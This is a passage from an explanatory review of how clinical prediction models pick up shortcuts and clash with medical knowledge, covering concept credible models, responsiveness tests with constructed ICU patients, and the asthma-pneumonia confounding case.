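The model that uses C alone has the same error however the correlations change, but the model with t = 0.5 has a smaller error until the shortcut reverses completely. A model can therefore lose accuracy when correlations change and still be the better choice.

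### Bottlenecks and concept credible models

A concept bottleneck model works like the last row of the table. One part estimates concepts that people can name, such as whether an X-ray shows a bone spur, and another predicts the outcome from those estimates alone. The second part therefore can't use shortcuts that don't affect the estimates, but it can't use U either, and no list of medical findings is complete.

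Wang, Jabbour and colleagues proposed two "concept credible models" that account for U. The residual version first trains a bottleneck, then trains a second model to predict the bottleneck's error. In the example, that error is U, so S doesn't help the second model if U and S are unrelated. If they are correlated, the second model can use S to predict part of the error, which reintroduces the shortcut.

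The EYE version combines the known concepts and the features computed by a standard network in one linear formula. It trains the weights with the EYE penalty, which treats the concepts as known factors and discourages weight on the network's features unless they improve the predictions. U improves the predictions, but S adds nothing beyond C.

The researchers set the penalty strength, λ, to the largest value at which accuracy on the validation data was not significantly worse than a standard network's. They counted a model as significantly worse if the whole 95% interval for its accuracy lay below the standard network's accuracy. The validation data also contained the shortcut, since a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut can't remove it.

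Linear versions of both models provably recover the true weights when the shortcut S and the known concept C are perfectly correlated and data are unlimited, although the residual version also needs U and S to be independent. If the correlation is less than perfect and S is not a combination of C and U, an ordinary linear model also finds the true weights with enough data. The two models therefore have a proven advantage only when the data can't separate the shortcut from the known concept.

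The argument rests on two assumptions:

- The shortcut doesn't affect the known concepts. Changing the scanner, for example, doesn't create or remove a bone spur.
- The shortcut adds nothing once the known concepts are available. If the radiological findings are known, the type of scanner gives no further information about the arthritis.

Nobody can test either assumption without knowing what the shortcut is, and hospital records can easily violate both. An earlier *C. difficile* infection is a known factor, but it appears in the record only if someone tested for it, so the recorded factor depends on the hospital's testing habits. The ward code may also help predict who will test positive, even when the model includes every antibiotic.

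With images, the first assumption can fail because a network has to estimate the concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a test in which a digit's colour correlated with whether it was odd or even, and the correlation was reversed in the test images. In every model tested, the network that estimated the concepts learned to rely on colour. One model reached about 90% accuracy once the researchers replaced its estimate of the number with the true value, so its reasoning from concepts was mostly sound, but its concept estimates were unreliable.

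### Grainy photographs of birds

Wang, Jabbour and colleagues first tested their models on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, labelled with attributes such as beak colour. The models had to name the species. The researchers added a shortcut by making each photograph grainy at one of ten levels, depending on the species, so the grain alone could narrow the 200 species down to about 20.

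They designed the experiment to satisfy both assumptions. The network that estimated the attributes learned from photographs whose grain did not depend on the species. In the other photographs, the level of grain depended on the species predicted by an attribute-only model, not on the true species, so it carried no information about the species beyond the attributes.

| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy on clean photographs |
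|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Standard network with the concepts added | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concept credible, residual | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| Concept credible, EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The standard network's accuracy fell 20 points when the shortcut disappeared. Adding the concepts without a penalty cut the drop to about 6 points, and the EYE penalty reduced it to less than 1. The bottleneck was stable, but without the unknown concepts it was 2 to 3 points less accurate than the credible models on clean photographs.

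An expert looking at attribution maps would not have noticed the shortcut. On three randomly chosen photographs, the maps for every model, including the standard network, highlighted the bird and not the background. Grain covers the whole picture, so the maps had no suspicious spot to highlight.

The researchers then tested cases that violated their assumptions. When they included the shortcut in the concept network's training data, both credible models still did best on clean photographs, except at the strongest setting. When they replaced some of the concepts with random numbers, the credible models still did better than the others until no real concepts were left. The residual version did worse when the grain depended directly on the true species, sometimes falling below the standard network. The EYE version continued to outperform the standard network, but the unpenalised network with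 the concepts did about as well as the EYE version until the shortcut was at its strongest.

### Chest X-rays and intensive-care records

In their medical experiment, the task was to detect oedema, or excess fluid in the lungs, in a set of 107,510 chest X-rays. The shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers discarded some X-rays of women with oedema and men without it until the correlation between being male and having oedema was 0.65. They then tested the models on samples in which this correlation ranged from −1 to 1.

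To get known concepts, the researchers trained another network to recognise an enlarged heart, since heart disease can lead to fluid in the lungs, and took the 2,048 numbers from its last layer. Medical knowledge guided the choice of task, but a doctor couldn't say what each number stands for, so the experiment is more a test of the penalty than of reasons a doctor would recognise. Being male had almost no correlation with an enlarged heart (−0.025), so the network was unlikely to use sex as a shortcut, but the 2,048 numbers could still have contained information about sex.

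All the models did much worse as the test correlation moved towards a full reversal. The EYE version did best across the range. It beat the bottleneck by the most when the test data resembled the training data, and the other models by the most when the correlation had reversed. The researchers repeated the experiment with training correlations from 0.7 to 1. The EYE version again did best when the training and test data were similar, but the plain bottleneck did better when they were very different.

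The rule for choosing λ probably explains this. Sex improved the predictions in the biased data even when the concepts were available, which violates the second assumption. The EYE version therefore has to use sex to match the accuracy of a standard network that uses it. The stronger the shortcut, the less the penalty can suppress it under this rule, whereas a bottleneck doesn't have to match another model's accuracy.

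A third experiment again used the PhysioNet intensive-care records and their 16 known factors. The researchers treated any other input as a shortcut if its correlation with a known factor exceeded a threshold, and set those inputs to zero in the test data. The EYE version performed best when the threshold was high, and second to the bottleneck when it was lower. The residual version did not clearly outperform the ordinary models, because many of the remaining inputs were correlated with those set to zero.

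The test partly guaranteed this result, because it deleted exactly the inputs that the EYE penalty moves weight away from. The result confirms that the penalty works as designed, but it is not evidence that these correlations break in real hospitals.

### Concepts taken from medical literature

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built bottlenecks whose concepts a doctor could read. A language model searched articles in PubMed, a database of medical research, and wrote 150 questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" Separate classifiers answered the questions for each image, and a linear formula combined the answers. A penalty pushed each weight in the formula towards the direction that the language model predicted from medical knowledge. The penalty improved accuracy after a shift, so agreement on the direction of each factor's effect helped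 here, in addition to agreement on which factors matter.

The researchers created ten shifts by linking the diagnosis to something irrelevant in training and reversing the link in testing. In one skin-lesion test, positive and negative cases came from different cities (Barcelona and Vienna) in training, and the cities were swapped in testing. The table shows the accuracy in this test, in a similar one with two collections of X-rays, and on data sets where no such link was added.

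| Model | X-ray collections, before / after reversal | Skin clinics, before / after reversal | X-rays, no added shortcut | Skin, no added shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network (ViT-L/14) | 99.9% / 0.1% | 99.2% / 10.0% | 70.2% | 84.3% |
| Bottleneck plus black box | 99.6% / 8.2% | 100.0% / 26.8% | 74.7% | 81.7% |
| Literature bottleneck | 91.6% / 52.3% | 88.2% / 77.5% | 73.1% | 78.1% |

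The standard network had learned to recognise where an image came from, and was wrong almost every time after the reversal. The literature bottleneck was far more robust, but its accuracy of 52.3% was barely better than chance. On skin images without an added shortcut, the bottleneck was 6 percentage points less accurate than the standard network.

The model in the middle row combines the same literature concepts with an unrestricted second model, much as the residual version does, and it failed almost as badly as the standard network. Including recognisable concepts therefore doesn't protect a concept credible model if another part of it can still use the shortcut.

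These reversals are also more extreme than any change likely to occur in a hospital. For example, moving a model from Barcelona to Vienna wouldn't make every sick patient healthy.

### Removing discharge cues from a language model

Developers can also look for shortcuts in a trained model and remove them. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) did this with BioClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text that they trained to predict from clinical notes whether patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. Of 1,956 stays at one academic hospital, 438 ended the next day.

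The notes contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". The researchers used SHAP, an attribution method that divides a prediction among the inputs, to find the words that most influenced the model's output. They masked those that were also on a list of discharge terms, such as "home", "dc" and "tomorrow". They then retrained the model on the masked notes and tested both the original and retrained models on unmasked notes.

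| Measure | Original model | Audited model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

Cho and colleagues report modest losses of this kind in several settings, but give figures for only this pair of models. The Brier score improved by about a quarter even though the ranking became slightly worse, so the gain probably came from more realistic probabilities. The audited model was also more conservative, missing 43% of next-day discharges compared with 32% for the other model.

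Whether the lower AUC is a real loss depends on when the phrases were written. If staff wrote "home tomorrow" after making the decision, the phrase won't be in the notes when the model has to make its prediction, so the AUC of 0.88 was never achievable in practice. If the surgeon wrote it before the prediction was due, ignoring it does make the model less accurate, although a prediction that mostly repeats the surgeon's plan is of little use to the surgeon.

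Cho and colleagues call the loss an intentional constraint, but they acknowledge that their method can't fully separate invalid cues from legitimate planning. Their test can't separate them either, because the test notes came from the same hospital and still contained the phrases. A model that relied less on those phrases was likely to score lower whether or not they were valid. A better test would use notes written before anyone had planned the discharge. If the audited model did better on those notes, the original model's advantage would have been false accuracy. The researchers also didn't try masking random words, so the better Brier score may have little to do with the discharge terms.

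Masking may not even remove the shortcut. In the researchers' own example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only "tomorrow", and the rest still suggests an early discharge. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) reports a shortcut that persisted after removal in a model that told waterbirds from landbirds partly by the background. Accuracy on the group of pictures the model handled worst was 25.8%. It fell to 13.9% when users deleted the background concepts, and ordinary retraining raised it only to 33.2% because the model began using new background concepts such as bamboo. It reached 51.9% when the researchers also reweighted and altered the training pictures to make the background less useful for predicting the type of bird.

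### Real shifts between hospitals and years

Few studies have tested credible models on naturally occurring shifts. In one of them, the 2018 *C. difficile* experiment, Wang and the other researchers trained models on earlier years and tested them on a later one. If shortcuts had stopped working by then, EYE should have improved relative to the other models, but its AUC was slightly lower than LASSO's. This is weak evidence against an advantage for EYE, because the experiment covered one hospital and the researchers didn't measure which correlations had changed.

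More evidence exists on models restricted to causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared them with unrestricted models on 16 prediction tasks, including sepsis, diabetes, hospital readmission and death in hospital. Each task had a natural shift, for example from one group of patients to another. In all 16, models with every available input were more accurate than models with only causal inputs, before and after the shift, and their accuracy fell no further than that of the causal models. Even inputs that were consequences of the outcome improved accuracy in the new setting.

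Some of the causal lists were short, with 5 of 40 inputs for sepsis and 5 of 7,491 for death in hospital. But longer lists, which included plausible causes, also did worse than using everything. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal inputs were best only when the shift was strong, much as C alone never beat the model with t = 0.5 in the example above. These results are evidence against discarding everything except known factors. Nastl and Hardt did not test a penalty like EYE, which keeps unlisted inputs that add information.

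Newer methods often replace the experts' list with something learned from data. *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026) penalises a model for relying on inputs that an algorithm doesn't identify as likely causes or as stand-ins for hidden causes. In the paper's simulation, this helped the model find robust predictors when a strong signal in the training data became noise in the test data.

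Londschien and colleagues tested a different penalty on real shifts, using records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. Their method, anchor regression, penalises a model if its average error differs between groups of patients, such as those from different databases. It improved predictions in new databases, most of all in those least like the training data. The penalty uses no list of known factors, so a model can become more robust to a change of hospital without agreeing more closely with medical knowledge.

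## Testing accurate models with constructed patients

The new pharmacy software exposed the billing model's flaw by separating two inputs that had always appeared together. Testers can separate them on purpose by editing a patient's record. If they add only the antibiotic to the record of a patient who had neither the antibiotic nor the bill, the antibiotic model's predicted risk rises, while the billing model's doesn't change.

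In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) took records of patients in fairly good condition, changed the readings until a clinician should be alarmed, and checked whether models that predict death raised the predicted risk enough to trigger an alert. They call this responsiveness. It is a form of agreement with medical knowledge that testers can measure from a model's behaviour, without readable weights. Unlike a direction score, it also depends on the size of the response. If the predicted risk rises from 1% to 2% while a patient's oxygen level collapses, the change is in the right direction but too small to trigger an alert.

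### Building a critical patient

The main task was to predict, from the first 48 hours of intensive care, whether a patient would die in hospital. The records came from two databases, MIMIC-III (21,139 stays, 13.2% ending in death) and eICU (30,681 stays, 11.5%). The researchers concentrated on three models: a logistic regression that used summaries of the readings, such as their mean and minimum; an LSTM, which is a neural network that processes the hourly readings in order; and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

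They built 177,507 test patients, nearly all from the records of five survivors, in four ways:

- For 7,075 cases they changed one vital sign. They replaced its 48 hourly values with random values around a chosen level, and repeated this for every level in the range found in the database.
- For 169,450 cases they changed two or six vital signs together.
- For 970 cases they changed scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates eye opening, speech and movement. Lower scores mean deeper unconsciousness.
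- For 12 cases they used gradient ascent, which makes a patient deteriorate in small steps.

Each step of gradient ascent follows the formula

new reading = old reading + α × G

where G is the rate at which the LSTM's predicted risk rises with that reading, and α sets the size of the step. The steps end near the point where the LSTM would raise an alert, which for this model was a predicted risk of 22%.

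Two doctors estimated the risk of death for 18 of the constructed patients. The researchers labelled the others from published ranges, so a patient whose readings stayed in a critical range counted as one who should trigger an alert. *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (Pias, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that extends the article, lists the doctors' estimates. One patient had a systolic blood pressure of 52, a heart rate of 21 and an oxygen saturation of 34%. The doctors estimated the risk of death at 75% and 95%, while the LSTM predicted 8%. The LSTM would have raised an alert for only three of the six patients of this kind.

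### Results by vital sign

The table shows how often each model was right when one vital sign changed. The last column shows what a model would score if it never raised an alert.

| Vital sign | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression | No alerts at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 65% | 13% | 59% | 13% |
| Temperature | 59% | 23% | 46% | 23% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
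| Oxygen saturation | 11% | 11% | 39% | 11% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 35% | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Glucose | 34% | 34% | 34% | about 33% |

The scores in the last column are above zero because each test also included levels outside the critical ranges. For diastolic pressure, 59 of the 250 levels were outside the critical ranges, so a model that never raised an alert would be right 23.6% of the time. All three models scored exactly that. In 11 of the 18 combinations of model and vital sign, the model apparently recognised no critical cases.

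The reported averages of 38% for the LSTM and the logistic regression and 22% for the channel-wise LSTM therefore make the models look better than they are. If the models raised no false alarms, the first two flagged about a fifth of the critical cases on average, and the channel-wise LSTM flagged about 1%.

Most of the models' risk curves were flat, only rose or only fell, although both very low and very high readings are dangerous. The LSTM responded to rapid breathing and low temperature but not to slow breathing or fever. A linear formula can't produce a U-shaped curve when all 48 readings shift together, and neither can a model with a monotonicity constraint.

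When six vital signs were dangerously low, the channel-wise LSTM recognised 98% of the cases, the LSTM 69% and the logistic regression 12%. When all six were dangerously high, the figures were 40%, 23% and 0.15%. The logistic regression predicted a lower risk for every constructed patient with six high readings than for the healthier patient that case was based on. Most vital signs had negative weights in this model, so higher readings reduced the predicted risk. The model was unsafe even though anyone could have seen this problem in its weights.

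The LSTM flagged eight of the 12 deteriorating patients, and each of the other models flagged four. The LSTM's result means little, because gradient ascent had used the LSTM's own predictions to bring these patients close to its threshold. The average risk it predicted for the patients it flagged was only 22% or 23%.

Other kinds of model also missed some abnormal vital signs. A random forest responded to most vital signs but not to rapid breathing, and XGBoost hardly responded to any. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, produced a U-shaped curve for systolic pressure but missed slow breathing and fever.

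### What the 66% counts

According to the article's abstract, the models "fail to recognize 66% of the injuries". Virginia Tech's press release, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), turned this into a claim that 66% of critical injuries in hospitals would go unnoticed.

"Injuries" almost certainly refers to the constructed coma-scale patients. The LSTM and the channel-wise LSTM each got 33.33% of these cases right, and the logistic regression got all of them right. The 66% is therefore probably the two neural networks' error rate on this one test, although neither the article nor the dissertation shows the calculation. It is not a share of real injuries or of all the constructed patients.

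It may also rest on very few cases, because two different networks are unlikely to both score exactly one third on hundreds of patients. The article illustrates each network with three injury cases, and the channel-wise LSTM raised an alert for one of its three. It estimated a risk of 58% for a patient with a moderate injury, but almost zero for one with a severe injury who could not move and spoke only inappropriate words.

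The coma-scale test included every possible combination of scores, some of which hardly make sense. In one combination, the patient holds a normal conversation but does not open their eyes or move, even in response to pain. Pias and colleagues count it as a mistake that the LSTM gave this patient a better chance of survival than one with a moderate injury.

### How a model can pass one test and fail the other

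Pias reports that, on the ordinary test data, an LSTM had an AUC of 0.85 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.49, compared with about 0.13 for a random ranking. The same model did not flag any constructed patient with a critical glucose level.

Pias and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to the rarity of extreme readings in the training data. Most readings were near the middle of the range, and the averages were similar for patients who survived and those who died. Mean systolic pressure, for example, was 121 in survivors and 117 in those who died, although mean coma scale scores differed more, at 12.3 and 9.2.

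An ordinary test set comes from the same records as the training data, so extreme readings are just as rare in it. Of about 3,200 test stays, two had critically low glucose, and one of these patients died. About 420 test patients died in all, so ranking the one with low glucose last for risk instead of first would lower the AUC by only about 0.002.

Correlation between vital signs is another likely reason. A real patient with a dangerous glucose level often has other signs of serious illness, and a model can use those instead. A constructed patient with only one altered reading has none of them.

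The dissertation's results for real patients support this explanation. Pias describes 65 test patients with critically high glucose as high-risk cases, but the published rates fit a group in which 15 died and 50 survived. On those figures, the LSTM flagged 11 of the 15 who died and 10 of the 50 survivors, with an AUC of 0.86. It ranked real patients with high glucose about as well as it ranked other patients, even though it didn't respond to glucose alone in the constructed patients. That failure is a danger mainly for patients whose glucose is the only warning sign.

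### Unlikely patients and doubtful labels

Some of the constructed patients are implausible. For example, nobody is likely to survive 48 hours with a heart rate of 21 and an oxygen saturation of 34%, so a model has no real cases of this kind to learn from. The researchers acknowledge that poor performance was somewhat expected because the constructed data differed so much from the training data, but they argue that the failures are still unacceptable because such conditions could occur in real life. Almost all the cases are also variations on five people, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent patients would.

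The thresholds are questionable too. The researchers treated a diastolic pressure of 60 or less as critical, but three of their five supposedly healthy starting patients averaged about 55 or 56. The average across the whole database was only 61.

Most real patients with critical readings do not die either. About 23% of those with critically high glucose died. For critically slow breathing, the published rates are consistent with 3 deaths among 29 patients, or about 10%, slightly below the 13% for all stays. Treatment may explain some of this. A model that gave every patient with critically slow breathing a 10% risk would be about right on average, but it would fail the test with constructed patients because 10% is below the alert threshold.

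The labels are least convincing in the cancer experiments. Pias and colleagues trained neural networks to predict five-year survival from 248,751 breast cancer records and 205,555 lung cancer records. They then changed the tumour size, the number of lymph nodes containing cancer or, for breast cancer, the grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. The breast cancer model raised no alert for any tumour size, up to 986 mm (almost a metre). It raised an alert for only 7% of survivors' records when the researchers changed them to grade 4, the highest grade.

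They counted all the other grade 4 cases as errors because they had labelled every patient with a grade of 2 or more as likely to die. But 79% of patients with grade 4 breast cancer in the same database survived for five years, so predicting survival from that grade alone is usually correct. When all three factors were severe, the model did raise alerts, for 90% of the altered survivors' records. The lung cancer model seemed more responsive to single changes, but 84% of the patients in its database had died, so a prediction of death was already more likely to be correct.

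The doctors' individual ratings of the six patients are much stronger evidence. The doctors sometimes disagreed about milder cases, such as a patient with a falling temperature, whose risk they rated at 90% and 40%. But no reasonable threshold can reconcile their ratings of 75% and 95% with the LSTM's 8%.

### Teaching a model the dangerous ranges

The researchers first tried two ways to correct the shortage of deaths in the training data. One, SMOTE, creates artificial patients by interpolating between real patients who died. The other gives each death more weight in training, here about six times the weight of a survival. Neither helped much, and some responses got worse. Interpolation can't produce readings more extreme than those already in the records.

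In the dissertation, Pias instead added a penalty that tells the model what risk to expect from each vital sign:

expected risk = a × z² + b

where z is the distance of the reading from its normal value, in standard deviations, and a and b are constants chosen by the developer. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the model's prediction and the expected risk. Unlike the EYE penalty, it acts on predictions and not on weights, so it also works for neural networks. The table shows the ranking measures for real patients and the share of critical constructed patients flagged.

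| Model | AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | Glucose | Respiratory rate | Systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0% | 18% | 8% |
| LSTM with penalty | 0.77 | 0.27 | 94% | 83% | 97% |
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0% | 75% | 13% |
| Transformer with penalty | 0.76 | 0.29 | 99% | 95% | 100% |

The penalty worked on the constructed patients, unsurprisingly, since it taught the models the same kind of rule that the test checks. Pias writes that it did so "without compromising baseline accuracy", but the AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.08 and the area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than a third. Under the 2018 definition, a model with such a loss would not count as credible.

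Among the 65 real patients with high glucose, the LSTM with the penalty flagged all 15 who died, but also 48 of the 50 survivors. Its AUC within this group fell from 0.86 to 0.64. The model had learned that high glucose is dangerous, but had become much worse at telling which of these patients would die.

This is evidence against this penalty more than against medical knowledge in general. In the dissertation's worked example, a patient who will die has a systolic pressure of 200 and a glucose level of 300, and the model correctly predicts a high risk of 70%. The formula gives a risk of 26% from the blood pressure and 33% from the glucose. Because it doesn't add the two risks together, the penalty pulls a good prediction down.

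Pias also tried combining a model with explicit rules. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the dissertation averages XGBoost's prediction with a score for three blood tests that indicate organ failure. In one example, XGBoost predicts a 15% risk for a patient with very bad results on all three tests, and averaging it with the score raises the risk to 55%. The dissertation reports a 4% improvement in the accuracy of early sepsis detection.

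### More realistic tests and language models

Later researchers have tried to make constructed patients more realistic. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) simulates patients moving through an emergency department during a mass-casualty incident. Under normal conditions, the simulated patients' median stay was 5.81 hours, compared with 5.85 for real patients. When the department was overloaded, models that predict whether a stay will exceed four hours missed an extra one to five long stays per 100 visits. The simulation determines how long each patient stays, so the testers don't have to choose the right answer. But the experiment tests how models respond to crowding, not to severe illness.

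*InterGenEHR+* (2026) generates a patient's whole clinical course from a written request, so the other vital signs can change along with the one the tester cares about. In its evaluation protocol, critical-care clinicians rate whether each course is physiologically plausible and, separately, whether it matches the request. Testers could use these ratings to discard implausible patients before counting a model's errors.

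Pias and colleagues suggest that language models could recognise obviously critical patients before a conventional model makes its prediction. Virginia Tech said in 2025 that the group was testing language models for tasks such as sepsis detection, but gave no results. Such a test would need real survivors as well as constructed emergencies, because language models can raise too many false alarms, as they did in Shao and colleagues' blood-clot experiment.

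## When the data and accepted medical knowledge disagree

Disagreement alone doesn't show whether to trust the model or medical knowledge, as the doubtful danger ranges in the tests by Pias and colleagues demonstrated. Researchers have closely studied three such conflicts, over asthma, intensive-care records and knee pain, and accepted knowledge fared differently in each.

### Asthma and pneumonia

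In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the computer scientist Rich Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive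 care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. In his slides, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. It could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing that input, but it couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and a network's predictions might lead doctors not to admit them. The team chose logistic regression, despite its lower AUC. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it.

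Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's data sets with a more flexible kind of readable model. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each "weight times input" in logistic regression with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The researchers also trained a version called GA2M, which adds terms that each depend on two inputs. Their data had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. They set aside 4,352 of these patients for testing.

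| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The most accurate model was one that doctors could read, and it too predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues propose that a developer either delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma, and advised investigating before editing those terms.

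Caruana and his colleagues did not report an AUC for a repaired model or check the doctors' explanation against treatment records. Neither deleting nor redrawing the asthma term produces a well-founded risk estimate for asthmatic patients. Deleting it gives them the same risk as otherwise identical patients without asthma, which doctors believe is too low. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how dangerous pneumonia is to asthmatic patients without intensive care, and the records probably contain few such patients. Caruana notes that withholding care to collect the missing data would be unethical.

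### Why a weight is not an effect

The table describes an invented hospital where the pattern is true of the data but unsafe to rely on. Assume that within each row, chance alone decides who gets intensive care, so that comparing the death rates in a row gives the effect of that care.

| Patients | Share given intensive care | Deaths with intensive care | Deaths with ordinary care | Deaths overall |
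|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 95% | 6% | 25% | 7.0% |
| 9,000 without asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

Asthma makes death more likely under both intensive and ordinary care. But a logistic regression that predicts death from asthma alone gives asthma a weight of −0.52, because most asthmatic patients get intensive care and most others don't. Among patients who get ordinary care, the effect of asthma corresponds to a weight of +0.89.

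The model's predictions, 7.0% and 11.2%, are exactly right as long as the hospital goes on treating patients as before. If the hospital instead uses the predictions to decide on treatment, and gives only ordinary care to everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, the asthmatic patients lose the extra care that had lowered their risk, and deaths among them rise from about 70 to 250.

Testing the model on more of the hospital's past records would not reveal the danger, and the repaired versions would score worse. The original model has an AUC of 0.52 on these patients, compared with 0.50 after deleting the asthma term and 0.48 after making its weight positive. When past treatment has produced the pattern, a model with a lower AUC on past records can lead to safer decisions.

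In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model correct for actuarial use. The model predicts how many patients will die under the care they normally get, which is what an insurer wants to know.

In the invented hospital, adding treatment as an input would solve the problem, because patients received it at random. Real doctors choose treatments for reasons the record may not contain. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) give an example from a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease, developed using data from more than 400,000 people. For a woman who smokes, takes blood-pressure medication and has a systolic pressure of 120, the model predicts an 11% risk over five years. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%.

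That isn't a reason for her to stop taking the drug. The likely explanation is that people on the drug had high blood pressure in the past, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model. Training a separate model on untreated people wouldn't help, because it would also predict about 8% for her.

An input can also get a misleading weight because of what else is in the model. An analysis of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom found a lower hazard of death from covid-19 for current smokers than for non-smokers. But the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. The weight on smoking was therefore based on comparing smokers with non-smokers who had the same lung health, which leaves out much of the harm of smoking. The analysts had warned against reading the weight as an effect of smoking, but van Geloven and colleagues report that this misreading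 almost led France to exclude smokers from its shielding policies.

A model meant to guide treatment should predict a patient's risk under each option, for example with and without the drug. Van Geloven and colleagues call these "predictions under interventions". Ordinary methods can produce them from randomised trials, but trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. With routine records, developers need causal inference methods and must assume, among other things, that they have measured the reasons for treatment.

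This complicates any check on the direction of a model's effects. The survey behind the prostate cancer constraints asked clinicians what would happen if one input rose while everything else stayed the same. That is close to a causal question, whereas a weight reflects which patients did worse, given the other inputs. The clinicians' answer and the weight can have opposite signs and both be correct. If a developer forces the weight on blood-pressure medication to be negative, the model will agree with medical knowledge, but the weight still won't measure the drug's effect. The model will also lose a useful sign that a patient has had high blood pressure.

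### Asking clinicians about 126 rules

The asthma rule was discovered because somebody happened to read it. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents a systematic way to search for such conflicts. The study used 17 inputs to predict death in hospital among 24,508 patients treated in intensive care at one hospital between 2001 and 2008. A program called RuleFit built many small decision trees, turned the paths through them into yes-or-no rules, and used LASSO to select 126. A rule might pick out patients over 75 with a systolic pressure below 80 and a coma score below 10.

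Fifteen clinicians rated on a five-point scale whether the patients described by each of 126 rules had a lower or higher risk of death than average. They didn't see the death rates, and took an average of 41 minutes to rate all the rules. The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and by the actual death rate, then looked at the rules whose two ranks differed most.

The rankings mostly agreed, but some of the exceptions revealed faults in the data. One exception involved the Glasgow Coma Scale. Staff can't assess the responsiveness of patients with a breathing tube, so the database gave these patients the lowest possible score. Clinicians took the score to mean a deep coma and expected many deaths. But 19% of the 6,493 patients with a tube died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 patients who had a low score and no tube. The database's maintainers confirmed the miscoding.

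Another exception concerned a measure of how well the lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. A high value is a good sign, but patients in some groups with high values died more often than the clinicians expected. The measurement was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Only 6% of patients with a missing value had a breathing tube, compared with 60% of those with a measured value, so the algorithm could use the measurement as a proxy for having a tube. Among patients with a high value, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The lower rate fits the clinicians' expectation.

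The oxygen measure was the most important input for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings. This would have counted as agreement in a comparison of input rankings, such as feature-ranking AP. The conflict appeared only because the clinicians had to state how dangerous particular values were.

In other cases, the clinicians were wrong. They overestimated the risk for patients in their late seventies and older who were otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood, although published research had linked both to death. Gennatas and colleagues attribute six of the 12 largest disagreements to these misjudgements and three to the faults in the data. The remaining three involve low coma scores, so the miscoding may have contributed to them too.

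### What the ratings did for performance

The researchers then used the disagreements to train new models. In one version of their method, each rule adds this term to the training objective:

λ × (difference in rank / spread of the clinicians' ratings) × |weight|

The penalty for using a rule grows with the gap between its two ranks. Dividing by the spread of the clinicians' ratings makes the penalty larger when the clinicians agree with each other. When λ = 0, their ratings have no influence, and when λ is very large, only rules with no disagreement between the two ranks remain. A simpler version deletes all rules above a chosen level of disagreement.

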